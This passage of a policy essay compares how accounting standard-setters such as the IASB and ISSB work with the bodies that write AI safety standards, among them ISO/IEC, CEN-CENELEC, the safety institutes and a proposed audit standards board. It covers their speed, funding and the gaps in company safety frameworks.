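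Gadinis and Fregoni argue that the ISSB gained from these retreats because companies and governments still wanted a common standard, and the ISSB had one that investors knew and that belonged to neither Washington nor Brussels. The timing only partly supports this, since jurisdictions with more than half of the world's output had already committed to the standards or to aligning with them by May 2024, before the EU began cutting its rules. The retreat may have brought in later adopters, but it also reduced the pressure on everyone, and Brazil loosened its requirement after both the US and the EU had pulled back.

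The ISSB's funding is less secure than the IASB's. Start-up funding of £8.1 million ends this year. That money and philanthropic gifts together made up nearly two fifths of the board's 2025 income. A new AI standards body would probably start out with the same kind of donors.

### ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the best-known private bodies that write technical standards. Their joint AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. It resembles the old IASC more than the IASB, since national delegations of mostly part-time experts each have one vote and try to reach consensus. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, so most are behind a paywall, and that they usually revise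 a standard only every five years.

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with these standards, and took fairness in language models as their test case. The interviewees respected ISO's reputation and procedures but described several problems:

- Few companies adopt the AI standards, because nothing makes them and industry groups and government institutes publish competing documents.
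- Delegates are used to settling technical questions, not moral ones. One interviewee said that an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain.
- Newcomers need about 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, and those who attend irregularly reopen questions that others had nearly settled.
- Some large technology companies place employees on several national committees, so that one company can influence several countries' votes.

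OpenAI and some other leading developers were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi's explanation is that internet companies had to agree on technical standards for their networks to connect, but an AI model works just as well if its developer ignores a safety standard. Accounting standards fall between the two, since a company can ignore them but may then pay more for capital.

### European bodies, institutes and an American committee

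*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the European Commission asked two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the detailed standards for the AI Act. A company that follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards were due in April 2025 but were so late that the EU postponed the duties they were meant to explain. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote.

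These standards cover high-risk uses of AI, not frontier models. For frontier models, the EU had independent experts draft the Code of Practice, which took about ten months from an opening meeting with nearly 1,000 participants. This was faster than the standards process, partly because the drafters did not need a consensus of national delegations.

Government evaluation institutes have the technical staff that standards bodies lack. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares three groups they could work through. A small group of like-minded countries would move quickly and have the expertise, but other countries might not accept its standards. A group that included the United States and China would be slower but could agree on basics such as plans for responding to incidents. A body open to all would have the most legitimacy but the least speed and expertise. The institutes' network has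 so far been a small group of like-minded countries, and it issued its first guidance 20 months after its founding.

In the United States, a committee called INCITS has started work on a formal standard for managing the risks of frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, welcomed the work. Büthe and Mattli would advise outsiders to look closely at who attends the meetings.

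### A board for audit standards

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed standards for auditing AI can do harm. A developer could pass an audit designed for last year's models and present the result as proof of safety. Test questions can also leak into training data once they are published in a standard. The paper proposes a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising what auditors do. Auditors would examine how a developer builds its models as well as the finished product, much as inspectors do in drug manufacturing and nuclear power. The board would also try to improve the industry's safety culture.

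The proposal deals with real weaknesses, but if auditors change their methods every few months, a reader can't easily compare this year's result with last year's, and a developer can't know in advance what it will have to show. The board would have to publish results under both the old and new methods for a while, as companies do when they change an accounting method.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, with private bodies writing standards under public supervision. They would keep the goals general, as the PCAOB does in its principles for financial auditors. One precedent they cite is NERC, which writes reliability standards for the American electricity grid. A federal regulator must approve those standards, which gives the government more control than the Monitoring Board has over the IASB.

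### What the company frameworks lack

Standard-writers could start from the safety frameworks that AI companies have already written. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's general standards on managing risk. The frameworks were more specific about AI. They set capability thresholds, specify when to run evaluations, and in some cases provide for outside testing and incident reports, which the general standards rarely cover.

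The ISO standards were better on the reasoning that connects these steps. They require an organization to define risk, justify its limits, and judge both the likelihood and severity of a harm. The company frameworks often leave this out. Readers can compare developers' limits when they are stated as numbers. For example, a developer that accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that its model causes 1,000 deaths and another that accepts one in 100 for 10 deaths are both accepting an expected 0.1 deaths a year. If both only promise to act when a model gives "significant" help to a novice, nobody can tell which is stricter. But researchers can't yet estimate such probabilities well, so a standard that required them might produce numbers with little evidence to support them.

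### Years for a standard, months for a model

Major accounting standards take a long time even after everyone agrees that the old rule is bad.

| Standard | Work began | Issued | Compulsory from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance (IFRS 17) | 1997 | 2017 | 2023 |
| Revenue (IFRS 15) | 2002 | 2014 | 2018 |
| Leases (IFRS 16) | 2006 | 2016 | 2019 |
| Price-regulated companies (IFRS 20) | 2012 | 2026 | 2029 |

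These standards took an average of 14 years to write and another four to take effect. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 that September and o3 in December. At that pace, a developer would announce about 40 models in the time the boards spent on the revenue standard, and five to ten in the 18 to 36 months it takes to write an ISO standard.

Some of the delay in accounting is deliberate. Companies need time to change their systems, and investors want figures they can compare over many years. The same is true of some AI rules. A requirement to report whether safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had and how many runs failed would still make sense several models later, but a particular hacking test with a pass mark might be useless within a year.

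Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal bodies like ISO standardize settled matters, such as how a company manages risk, while faster organizations, such as government institutes and industry groups, write the detailed tests. Their evidence comes from fairness, where researchers had years of earlier work to draw on. The case for leaving tests of dangerous capabilities to faster bodies is probably stronger, because there is less earlier work to draw on.

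The ISSB already works this way, with short general standards that refer companies to separate industry metrics. But Australia kept the general standards and removed the references to the metrics, which readers need to compare two mining companies. A government could likewise keep general AI rules and drop the list of tests, unless its law required the current version of the list. It might hesitate to give an outside body that power, as the EU hesitated with the IASB. As a compromise, a new test could apply as soon as the institutes publish it and lapse after a year unless the regulator confirms it.

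Such a body should be easier to fund than an accounting standard-setter. The IASB cost about $39 million to run in 2025, and METR alone has raised more than that in commitments this year. The greater danger is dependence on a few donors. Thousands of companies use IFRS, but there are few frontier developers, and any of them could threaten to stop giving. A compulsory fee for the standard-setter, like the one New York charges for its new office, would remove that threat.
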